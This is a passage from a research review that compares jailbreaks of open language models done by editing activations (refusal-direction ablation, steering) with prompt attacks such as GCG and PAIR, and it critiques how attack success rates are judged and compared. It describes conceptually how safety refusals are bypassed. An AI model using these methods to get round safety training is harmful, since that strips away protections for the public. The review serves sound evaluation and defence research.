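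In the larger sample, harmful requests formed a cluster and successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside it, often in regions of their own. Gao and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on activations staying within a boundary around the cluster. When they shifted activations in random directions, refusals dropped sharply beyond a certain distance. Limiting unusually large activation values blocked more than 98 percent of jailbreaks on average. On this account, jailbreaks all move activations out of the region where the model refuses, but they can do so in different directions. That would also fit Korznikov and colleagues' finding that random steering sometimes causes compliance. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and the cluster maps compress thousands of dimensions into a few.

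Kirch and colleagues tested more directly whether the features behind one jailbreak also explain others. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from a prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used about 10,800 prompts covering 300 harmful requests, and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Some probes were linear, which means they used a weighted sum of the activation values, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

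When the training data included every attack method, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate on three models and at least 70 percent accurate on the other two. Guessing would give 50 percent on all five. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy fell to between 41 and 79 percent, depending on the model and the type of probe. It was highest on the Mistral model, which had the least safety training. Non-linear probes were no better overall than linear ones on unfamiliar attacks.

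This is evidence against a simple signature common to all jailbreaks, but part of the drop may come from the probe's cutoff, the score at which it starts predicting that a jailbreak will succeed. A cutoff that suits familiar attacks may not suit a new one, so a probe could rank the new prompts fairly well and still misclassify many of them.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide changes to activations. On 100 plain harmful requests, the models complied 21 percent of the time with unchanged activations, 28 percent with changes guided by a linear probe and 41 percent with changes guided by a non-linear one. The non-linear probes seem to have found features that influence compliance but that a single direction misses. The researchers acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

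### Why harm scores rank successful jailbreaks the wrong way round

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that successful jailbreaks had lower internal harm scores than failed ones, as expected if jailbreaks work by making requests look less harmful to the model. Their main test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on Llama 3.1 8B, each presented both plainly and with one of five types of jailbreak framing. They trained a classifier on the model's attention to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

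The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random item from one group than to a random item from another. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. The framings raised the rate of harmful replies from 5 to 27 percent and lowered the AUROC for separating harmful and harmless requests from 0.94 to 0.80. Among the harmful requests with a framing, the AUROC for separating the 27 successes from the 73 failures was 0.22, so a random success would have a lower harm score than a random failure 78 percent of the time.

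With a cutoff meant to block 5 percent of harmless prompts, a filter based on such scores stopped 42.5 percent of the failed jailbreaks but only 14.8 percent (4 of 27) of the successful ones.

The ranking was reversed more strongly for some models and attacks than for others. When Luo and colleagues calculated a separate score for each model, the AUROC for success was 0.08 on Qwen, where only ten jailbreaks succeeded, and 0.47 on Mistral, which is close to chance. Across seven stronger attacks on Llama, including GCG and PAIR, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.48. A second automated judge classified only 14 of the 27 successes in the main test as successful, though the AUROC was still 0.22.

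The result fits Ball and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks produce a weaker harm signal in a model, but it does not show that they succeed by weakening that signal. The drop in a request's score when the researchers added a framing predicted success poorly, with an AUROC of 0.42. Requests with low scores before framing were also more likely to succeed without it, although only five did. Part of the pattern may come from these requests that already had low scores. Lower scores for framed requests were still associated with success after the researchers adjusted for the plain request's score and the type of framing.

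The activations contain information about which jailbreaks will work. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict jailbreak success instead of harmfulness, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93, and 0.88 on a type of framing left out of its training. This does not necessarily contradict the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found, because the two tests differ. Luo and colleagues tested transfer between templates applied to the same set of requests, and they do not claim that their classifier would work on entirely different kinds of attack.

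### What a shared mechanism would mean for comparing attacks

If jailbreak prompts and ablation both work by weakening the same refusal signal, ablation's success rate should be roughly the upper limit for prompts, because ablation removes the signal completely. Models that resist one attack should also tend to resist the other, and adding a jailbreak prompt to an ablated model should make little difference. If the mechanisms differ, a model could resist one attack but not the other, and neither success rate would predict the other.

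The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest for optimized suffixes. Arditi and colleagues linked a suffix to weaker activation along the refusal direction, and Ben-Tov and colleagues showed by intervention that suffixes act at the formatting tokens just before the reply. The evidence supports a partial overlap for templates and rewritten prompts. Their activation shifts share a component that can cause compliance, but their effects on harm and refusal signals vary with the prompt and the model. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

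Similar activations just before a reply are weak evidence on their own. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests at the final marker only because the model is about to answer both. A more informative test would apply jailbreak prompts and activation edits to the same requests and check whether blocking one internal change stops both attacks.

Ablation and prompt rewriting can both weaken refusal, but they may have different effects on how the model represents the request. After ablation, the model may still represent the request as harmful. A rewrite can lead the model to represent the request as harmless, and it may also change what is being requested. Two attacks with equal success rates could therefore produce replies that differ in how fully they answer the original request.

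## How attack success is scored and when two rates can be compared

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success. Some studies count every reply that lacks an apology, while others count only replies that would help someone carry out the request. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow an attack. These choices can move a rate from near zero to near 100 percent, so prompts and activation edits must be compared under the same definition of success and the same number of attempts.

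### The formula

The simplest version gives an attack one try at each of n requests:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(request, response)

J is the judge's ruling, which is 1 for harmful compliance and 0 for anything else, and Σ adds up the rulings for all n requests. Many studies instead allow up to K tries and count a request as a success if any of the responses passes:

ASR within K tries = (number of requests with at least one success) / n

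Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the attack success rate (ASR) within a set number of tries is a share of requests, not of responses. If a model gives 99 refusals and one harmful reply to every request, its ASR within 100 tries is 100 percent.

### What each judge counts as success

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts a success if it finds none. It doesn't check whether the response answers the request or even makes sense, so Arditi and colleagues reported a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

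The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, checks whether a response does what the particular request asked for. It comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that tested 18 attack methods on 33 models using the same requests and scoring.

Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that earlier judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work, and propose scoring how useful a response is. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is from 1 to 5:

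score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer with s = 5 and c = 4 scores 7/8, or about 0.88. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success.

Suppose a tester attacks the model that refuses questions about baking bread and gets the following ten responses, one to each of ten requests.

| Response | Number | Phrase matching | Safety classifier | StrongREJECT score |
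|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 2 | Success | Success | 1.00 |
| Full recipe containing "As an AI" | 1 | Failure | Success | 0.88 |
| Vague advice to mix flour and water | 2 | Success | Success | 0.38 |
| Refusal in unusual words | 2 | Success | Failure | 0 |
| One word repeated to the end | 1 | Success | Failure | 0 |
| Refusal beginning "I'm sorry" | 2 | Failure | Failure | 0 |

The ASR is 70 percent by phrase matching, 50 percent by the safety classifier and 30 percent by StrongREJECT with a cutoff of 0.5. The mean StrongREJECT score is 0.36. Phrase matching gives the highest rate even though it misses one of the three full recipes.

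Real gaps between scoring methods can be much wider. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight prompt attacks on three open models, using 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data and translated the replies back. Its success rate across the three models was 96.0 percent when scored by phrase matching, 62.7 percent by a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7 percent by a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna 7B and found that 31 were only the request translated back into English.

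The preference-trained classifier was sometimes the stricter of the two model-based judges. It scored a science-fiction template at 0 percent, while the judge using the StrongREJECT instructions scored it at 37.3 percent. No fixed correction can therefore convert one judge's rates into another's.

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually choose a judge by comparing its rulings with human labels. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), phrase matching agreed with the labels on 56.0 percent of 300 examples, Llama Guard on 72.0 percent and the HarmBench classifier on 78.3 percent. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports 82 and 90 percent for the HarmBench classifier in two settings, so a judge's accuracy depends on the responses it assesses. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges still produced success rates about 30 percent apart on the same two models.

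Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Two experts who labelled 700 responses for *GuidedBench* (2025) agreed on 93.4 percent of them. Labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) used 2,000 hand-labelled responses and counted a response as a success only if it was both relevant and harmful, whereas other studies check only whether the model refused.

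Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested two judges, phrase matching and a version of Llama Guard, on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses to 50 harmful requests. Phrase matching agreed with the researchers' labels of refusal or compliance 68 percent of the time, and Llama Guard 86 percent. Phrase matching identified every compliant response but only 36 percent of the refusals, because the model often refused in words that weren't on the list of refusal phrases. Llama Guard identified 88 percent of the compliant responses and 84 percent of the refusals.

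Those figures fit an even split of 25 compliant responses and 25 refusals. On that split, phrase matching would count 16 refusals as successes and report an ASR of 82 percent instead of 50. Llama Guard would miss three compliant responses and count four refusals as successes, and so report 52 percent. A judge can therefore be wrong about one response in seven and still produce an accurate rate if its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With only 50 responses, the accuracy figures are uncertain by 10 points or more.

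Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. On average,

measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, two models each comply half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. For one model, t is 0.9 and f is 0.3, so its measured rate is 60 percent. For the other, t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so its measured rate is 46 percent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's different error rates on the two models.

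The same thing can happen when one judge scores two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may make a model give confused replies that judges mistake for harmful ones. Activation edits can break a model's text in other ways. Testers need to use the same judge for both attacks and also measure its errors separately on each attack's responses.

### Requests, baselines and settings

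Two rates are comparable only if the attacks were tested on the same requests, or on requests of the same kind and difficulty. Some test sets contain requests that no model needs to refuse, and answering them raises the ASR even though the model has done nothing unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak evaluation by Chu and colleagues and found that some were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

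With only 50 requests, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one attack works better.

Subtracting the direct-request baseline from an attack's ASR shows how much the attack added. Chu and colleagues found that plain requests succeeded 31 percent of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52 percent on Vicuna 7B, so an attack with a 60 percent ASR would have added 29 points on Llama 2 7B and 8 on Vicuna 7B. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also reports considerable success for plain JailbreakBench requests on older models, and suggests that some of these requests may no longer violate updated policies.

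Some researchers avoid the problem by testing only requests that the model refuses without an attack. Yang and colleagues did this with 100 requests, so their baseline is zero by construction. Their rates aren't directly comparable with those from a full test set, which also includes requests the model would have answered anyway.

The system prompt has to match too, because it strongly affects how often ablation succeeds on Llama 2. HarmBench requires each model's default system prompt, but Arditi and colleagues report results both with and without it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the chat template, the markers placed around the user's text, also affects ASR.

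Response length can affect both what the model says and how the judge scores it. A short limit can cut a response off before its harmful details or before a late refusal. Arditi and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, as HarmBench suggests, while Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, allowed 256. Dang and Ngo found that after one activation edit, Google's Gemma 2 9B stopped opening its replies with a refusal but still deflected the request later in the reply in 116 of 240 cases. Reasoning models need a longer limit, because the chain of thought can use up the tokens before the answer begins.

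Chouldechova and colleagues also point to a HarmBench result in which measured success fell as models generated more tokens. They consider it plausible that the judge's error rate changed with response length.

### How extra tries raise a success rate

Chat software often picks each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

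1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this is 1 percent for one try, 60 percent for 90 tries and 98 percent for 392.

Huang and colleagues reported that varying the sampling settings jailbroke Llama 2 13B on 89 percent of requests, compared with 31 percent for the gradient-based method GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89 percent came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, whereas GCG had one response per request. The two rates therefore can't show which method is more effective.

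Repeating the same request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 requests from Llama 2 7B, using highly random sampling and no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original evaluation had reached 88 percent on this model with about 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap is approximate, but an attack that uses many tries needs to be compared with a baseline that uses as many.

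Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on 50 other requests. With one response per request, Llama 2 7B complied with none of them according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100 percent by phrase matching, 80 percent by the preference-trained classifier and 50 percent by the StrongREJECT instructions. One researcher read the responses informally and estimated the ASR at about 42 percent.

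The spread between those judges grew partly because each extra try gives a judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of refusals, independently each time, a model that refuses all 100 tries at every request will still be scored as jailbroken on 63 percent of requests, compared with 1 percent if each request is tried once.

The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64 percent of the time and the science-fiction template 32 percent. The rewriting attack generated up to 25 responses per request, and the template only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16 percent and the template rose to 66 percent. They also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

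For an activation edit, a try can be a new sample, a different strength or a different direction. Arditi and colleagues applied one direction to every test request and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each request got a single try. Choosing the best setting for each request gives the attack more tries, and a prompt attack should then get a similar number.

### Activation Surgery and the objection to comparing rates

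Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) show in *Activation Surgery* how much the effort spent on each request can matter for an activation-space attack. They pair each harmful request with a harmless twin that differs in as few tokens as possible. If the request were "How do I bake a loaf?", the twin might be "How do I buy a loaf?" They run the model on both and, layer by layer, move parts of the harmful request's final activation towards the twin's.

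The researchers tested 520 requests on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, trying 32 settings of the edit on each. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into refusals, unrelated answers and actionable answers. Because it often labelled vague answers as actionable, a model compared the responses GPT-4.1 had accepted in pairs to rank them, and people then read the top three for each request. A request counted as a success if at least one of those three was actionable. The attack success rate was 32.8 percent, compared with 7.1 percent without the attack.

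The baseline used one unedited response per request, while the attack used the best of 32. Part of the increase may therefore come from the extra attempts. Applying 32 random edits of similar size to each request would test this.

On the 236 requests about cyberattacks and bypassing security, the ASR was 39.8 percent with one twin per request. It rose to 69.1 percent when the researchers tried up to three twins by hand. If each twin had succeeded independently 39.8 percent of the time, three would have reached 78 percent. One would expect the lower figure if some requests tend to fail with every twin.

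Jenny and colleagues declined to compare their rates with those of prompt attacks, partly because their attacker controls the model's computation and leaves the text unchanged, while most jailbreak studies assume an attacker who can only change the text. More importantly, they say, published studies define success differently. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal, even a vague or incomplete one, whereas Jenny and colleagues require an actionable answer. They add that rates depend heavily on how much effort goes into each request, and cite the rise to 69.1 percent, which did not necessarily make the answers more actionable.

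These are good reasons not to compare 32.8 percent with a figure from another paper, but researchers could still design a study to compare the two kinds of attack. They could run prompt attacks on the same 520 requests, allow the same number of responses, and use the same ranking and human reading to score the results. The attacks would still require different access to the model, which affects who could use each one, but both could be measured on an open-weight model.

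### Further checks for activation edits

A strong edit can damage a model so badly that it repeats a few words or produces nothing. Phrase matching counts such output as a success because it contains no refusal, and trained judges can disagree about it almost completely. Dang and Ngo removed a refusal direction at only the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, and half of the responses collapsed into repetition. Of 120 collapsed responses, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7 percent harmful and Llama Guard labeled 98.3 percent harmful, though the two judges agreed on fluent responses.

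This disagreement made two versions of the edit look far more different than they were. Llama Guard scored the standard version at 64.8 percent ASR and a corrected version, which rarely caused collapse, at 18.4 percent. When Dang and Ngo counted collapsed responses as failures, the rates were 15.8 and 17.3 percent.

They identified collapsed text by compressing it, since repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary prose. The test applied only to responses of at least 200 bytes, so empty or very short output needs a separate check. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that labeled responses harmful when they contained only unknown-token or end-of-text markers.

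An edit can also leave a model fluent but less capable, which makes its harmful answers less useful. Souly and colleagues found that prompt jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to reduce a model's capabilities. Researchers often check for utility loss with a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and *TamperBench* limits how much utility loss an attack may cause. These exams can miss large changes because the model only has to prefer the right letter out of four. In Dang and Ngo's tests, exam scores moved by at most 0.7 points even when an edit substantially changed the wording of 88 percent of replies to harmless requests. Most of the changed replies were about as good as the originals, so testers need to assess quality as well as similarity.

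Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found a similar blind spot in steering designed to block jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they generated ten harmless requests that shared its structure or some of its words. Steering could make models refuse many of these requests while leaving exam scores nearly unchanged.

Activation edits also need the random-direction control described earlier, and the random edits should get as many tries per request as the real one.

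Researchers should test a direction on different requests from those they used to find it. Otherwise the direction may fit details of particular requests and appear more general than it is. Arditi and colleagues removed any overlap between the requests they used to calculate the direction, choose among candidates and test the result. Splitting one collection at random may still leave near-duplicates on both sides of the split. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, contains such near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues used one collection to find the direction and another to test it.

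In prompt attacks, a suffix optimized on several requests should likewise be tested on new ones, and the model that guides an attack shouldn't also score it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen3 model they used for StrongREJECT scoring also helped write or select prompts for some of their attacks.

### What a fair comparison must report

- The exact model, its system prompt and chat template, and any filters around it
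- The test requests, their number and categories, and how the researchers kept them separate from the requests used to develop each attack
- The direct-request baseline, with one try and with as many tries as the attacks had
- The judge, its definition of success, and its error rates for each model and attack
- The number of tries per request, including every setting, direction or twin prompt, and the rule for choosing among the responses
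- The response limit and the sampling method
- The share of empty or incoherent responses, counted as failures
- The loss of ordinary ability, measured on open-ended replies as well as exams
- For activation edits, the ASR of random edits of the same kind and size

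## Success rates across families of instruction-tuned text models

Two papers report success rates for activation edits and prompt attacks on the same open text models. Both test on HarmBench's 159 standard requests and judge the responses with HarmBench's classifier. Neither kind of attack is consistently more successful. One fixed edit does as well as prompts optimized for each request on some models but barely works on others, and a stronger edit or prompt attack can reverse which kind succeeds more often.

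### One edit against prompts on Llama 2 and Qwen

Arditi and colleagues tested the permanent form of ablation, a weight edit that removes the refusal direction, on three Llama 2 models and three Qwen models. The table compares its success rates with those of five prompt attacks. All figures are percentages, and every column except the one marked "no system prompt" shows results with the model's default system prompt.

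| Model | No attack | Edit | Edit, no system prompt | Shared suffix | Transferred suffix | Human templates | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 5.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 48.4 | 28.4 | 79.5 | 58.0 |
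| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | 36.6 | 42.2 | – | 54.5 |

The edit, the two suffixes and the templates are universal attacks, whereas GCG and PAIR start again for each request. The shared suffix comes from a GCG search on the target model that covers many requests at once. The transferred suffix comes from a search over several models, so that an attacker can reuse it on other models. AutoPrompt, an older gradient method, had a lower success rate than GCG on every model where both have results.

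On Qwen 7B, the edit's success rate is 79.2 percent, nearly the same as GCG's 79.5 percent, and the two rates are also nearly the same on Qwen 14B. On Llama 2, the edit trails GCG at every size, by 12 percentage points on the smallest model and 32 on the largest. Among the universal attacks, the edit has the highest rate on all three Qwen models and a slight lead on Llama 2 7B, but both universal suffixes have higher rates than the edit on the two larger Llama 2 models.

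The test sets may not match exactly. The rates for GCG, PAIR and plain requests are all multiples of 0.5 percent, as they would be with 200 requests but not with 159. These figures probably come from HarmBench's published runs on a slightly larger set of standard requests. The difference in test sets could shift a rate by a few points, enough to matter for the ties on Qwen but not for the large gaps on Llama 2.

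Success rates differ more between the two families than between the attacks. GCG, PAIR and the templates all succeed far more often on Qwen than on Llama 2, and so does the edit when the system prompt is present. Arditi and colleagues classify Qwen as aligned by fine-tuning and Llama 2 as aligned by preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. The table can't show whether the training method is responsible, because it covers only two families and they differ in many other ways.

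### How much the system prompt matters

Leaving out the system prompt raised the edit's success rate from 22.6 to 79.9 percent on Llama 2 7B and from 4.4 to 62.9 percent on Llama 2 70B. On the three Qwen models, the rate changed by less than 10 points and fell on two of them. Most of the difference in success rate between the families therefore disappears without the system prompt.

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. These guidelines could lead Llama 2 to refuse even after the edit, but an additional analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the wording alone doesn't account for the gap. They think the two families may respond differently to system-level instructions in general.

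On Llama 2 7B, GCG's 34.5 percent was measured with the system prompt and the edit's 79.9 percent without it, so the two figures don't show that the edit is more than twice as effective. Anyone who can run GCG has the weights and can also leave out the system prompt, but the comparison includes no GCG results without it.

The rate without the system prompt applies to an attacker who downloads Llama 2. Someone using a product built on Llama 2 can't remove the system prompt or apply the edit. Without a copy of the same weights on which to run GCG, that person is limited to PAIR, the templates and suffixes found elsewhere, none of which succeeded more than 17 percent of the time on any Llama 2 model.

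### Stronger edits and stronger prompts

Piras and colleagues tested three edits and two prompt attacks on eight models, each with its default system prompt. The edits removed one direction calculated from averages, one direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient-based method, or the best combination of two to seven directions. The prompt attacks were GCG and an adaptive attack that combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search for each request. The figures are percentages.

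| Model | No attack | One direction (averages) | One direction (gradients) | Several directions | GCG | Adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 59.1 | 32.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 88.1 | 1.9 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 40.3 | 81.8 |
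| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 96.0 | 38.4 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 | 5.0 | 93.7 |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 25.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Whether Llama 3 8B appears more vulnerable to activation edits or to prompts depends on which attacks a researcher compares. Removing one direction succeeds on 15.1 percent of requests and GCG on 1.9 percent, which would suggest that the model is more vulnerable to edits. The adaptive prompt succeeds on 91.2 percent, which would suggest the opposite. The success rates for removing several directions and for the adaptive prompt differ by only 3 points, well within the margin of error for 159 requests.

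Across the seven ordinary models (a later section covers the hardened Mistral model), removing the averaged direction has a higher success rate than GCG on five, but beats the adaptive prompt only on Qwen2.5 3B. Removing several directions beats GCG on all seven and the adaptive prompt on six. Most of the six leads over the adaptive prompt are small. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, only the leads on Qwen 14B and Qwen2.5 3B are larger than chance would easily produce.

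Testing only GCG makes the newer models look more resistant to prompt attacks than they are. GCG succeeds about 80 percent of the time on the first Qwen models, 40 percent or less on Qwen2.5, and 5 percent or less on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. On those last two models, the adaptive prompt succeeds on more than 90 percent of requests.

The averaged direction can be just as misleading about edits. On Gemma 2 9B it has a success rate of 38.9 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for a direction found with gradients. A single direction is therefore enough on that model, but the averaged one was a bad choice. Using gradients does not guarantee a better direction. On Qwen 14B, the gradient-based direction performs no better than plain requests.

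The number of directions needed also varies. Removing two brings the success rate to 82.4 percent on Llama 3 8B and 93.1 percent on Gemma 2 9B, and removing more adds little. On Llama 2 7B, removing two gives only 7.5 percent, four gives 45.9 percent and seven gives 59.1 percent. The table reports results for the most effective number of directions on each model, which slightly overstates the edit's effectiveness. Using seven for every model would lower the rate by at most 1.3 points on the ordinary models.

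Each kind of attack had an advantage. Piras and colleagues chose the directions for their activation edit by maximizing the HarmBench classifier's score on practice requests, and the same classifier scored the final test, so the edit's score may reflect the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's weaknesses. The prompt attacks could adapt to each test request, while the edit stayed fixed.

### Where the two papers disagree

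Three models appear in both papers, which makes it possible to check one set of results against the other.

| Model and attack | Arditi and colleagues | Piras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no attack | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, one direction | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 7B, no attack | 7.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 7B, one direction | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GCG | 79.5 | 79.3 |
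| Qwen 14B, no attack | 9.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 14B, one direction | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B, GCG | 83.5 | 82.4 |

The two papers' GCG rates agree to within 2 points, perhaps because both took them from HarmBench's published runs. The serious conflicts are in the rates for the edit on Llama 2 7B and for plain requests on Qwen.

On Llama 2 7B, 22.6 percent is 36 successes out of 159, so chance can't explain why the other paper found none. Both papers kept the default system prompt and used the same judge, but they calculated and applied the direction differently. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from several collections and considered every marker token, while Piras and colleagues drew many more requests from one collection and used only the last token. Arditi and colleagues also edited the activations at two points in every layer, while Piras and colleagues edited them at one.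 Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, but neither paper tests them separately.

Later attempts suggest that single-direction results on this model are fragile. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) ran Arditi and colleagues' procedure on seven ordinary chat models with 100 pairs of requests. It produced no usable direction on five of them, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, because every candidate failed the procedure's checks on refusals and on harmless requests. Chen and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would help. On one hardened version of Llama 3, the procedure worked with 100 pairs and failed with 871.

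In *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, Zhang and Sun (2026) removed a single refusal direction, which they derived themselves, from Llama 2 7B. The same judge scored the edit as successful on 73 percent of HarmBench requests and 1.3 percent of AdvBench requests. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a small sample doesn't explain the low figure. A success rate for removing one direction from Llama 2 7B therefore applies only to the method and set of requests used.

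The conflicting results for Qwen 7B are for the model before any attack, when it complies with 7.0 percent of plain requests in one paper and 43.4 percent in the other. The figures for Qwen 14B differ by just as much. The lower figures fit better with Arditi and colleagues' separate JailbreakBench test, in which their chat models, including these two, refused nearly all plain requests.

A difference in the chat template could produce a gap of this size. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the marker tokens after a request can reduce refusals on Llama 3 8B by a similar amount. A different model release, response limit or sampling method could also contribute. None of these would explain why the rates under attack stayed so close on Qwen 7B, unless attacks push the model near a ceiling where such details no longer matter.

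The edit's apparent effect depends on the choice of baseline. Removing one direction raises the success rate on Qwen 7B by 72 points in the first paper and by 38 in the second, although the final rate is about 80 percent in both.

### Results from 2026

Newer activation attacks have high success rates on most ordinary open models, including Llama 2 7B. The papers that introduce them rarely test prompt attacks on the same models, so their results are better evidence of how the choice of activation edit affects success than of how edits compare with prompts.

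Chen and colleagues developed a steering method that adjusts its direction according to the model's replies and sets its strength separately for each model. They tested it on 200 requests, half from HarmBench and half from StrongREJECT, and scored the replies in three ways. The HarmBench column gives the share of successes, from 0 to 1, and the other two columns give mean scores for how useful the replies were.

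| Model | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned judge | StrongREJECT, prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The fine-tuned judge gives the lowest scores of the three judges on every model except Gemma 2 9B, even though the researchers used it to develop the attack, which might have inflated its scores. The two StrongREJECT judges differ by as much as 0.31 on the same replies. This is at least as large as the difference between any two models under a single judge, so a ranking of the models is unreliable.

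Earlier steering methods did well on some of these models and failed on others. One method scored 0.88 on Qwen2.5 14B and 0.03 on Llama 3 8B by the HarmBench classifier. Another scored 0.79 on Llama 3 8B and 0.22 on Gemma 2 9B. Chen and colleagues attribute the first method's failures to its fixed target, which suits models with large activations but pushes the activations of other models much too far. In such cases, a low success rate results from a badly adjusted attack and does not show how well the model's safety training works.

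Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, limited damage to the model by allowing only settings that raised perplexity on ordinary text by at most 5 percent on practice examples. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise indicates that the edit has impaired the model. Within that limit, subtracting the usual difference between average activations succeeded on 91 percent of 100 JailbreakBench requests for Qwen2.5 7B, 76 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 94 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Their own method, which adapts the direction to each activation, reached 96, 86 and 94 percent.

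A third method in the same test, Curveball, had a success rate of 2 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and zero on the other two models. It reached high rates on Qwen and Gemma, but only at settings that exceeded the perplexity limit. Abdullaev and colleagues add that its inventors fitted it on 1,500 to 2,000 examples, while this test used 256.

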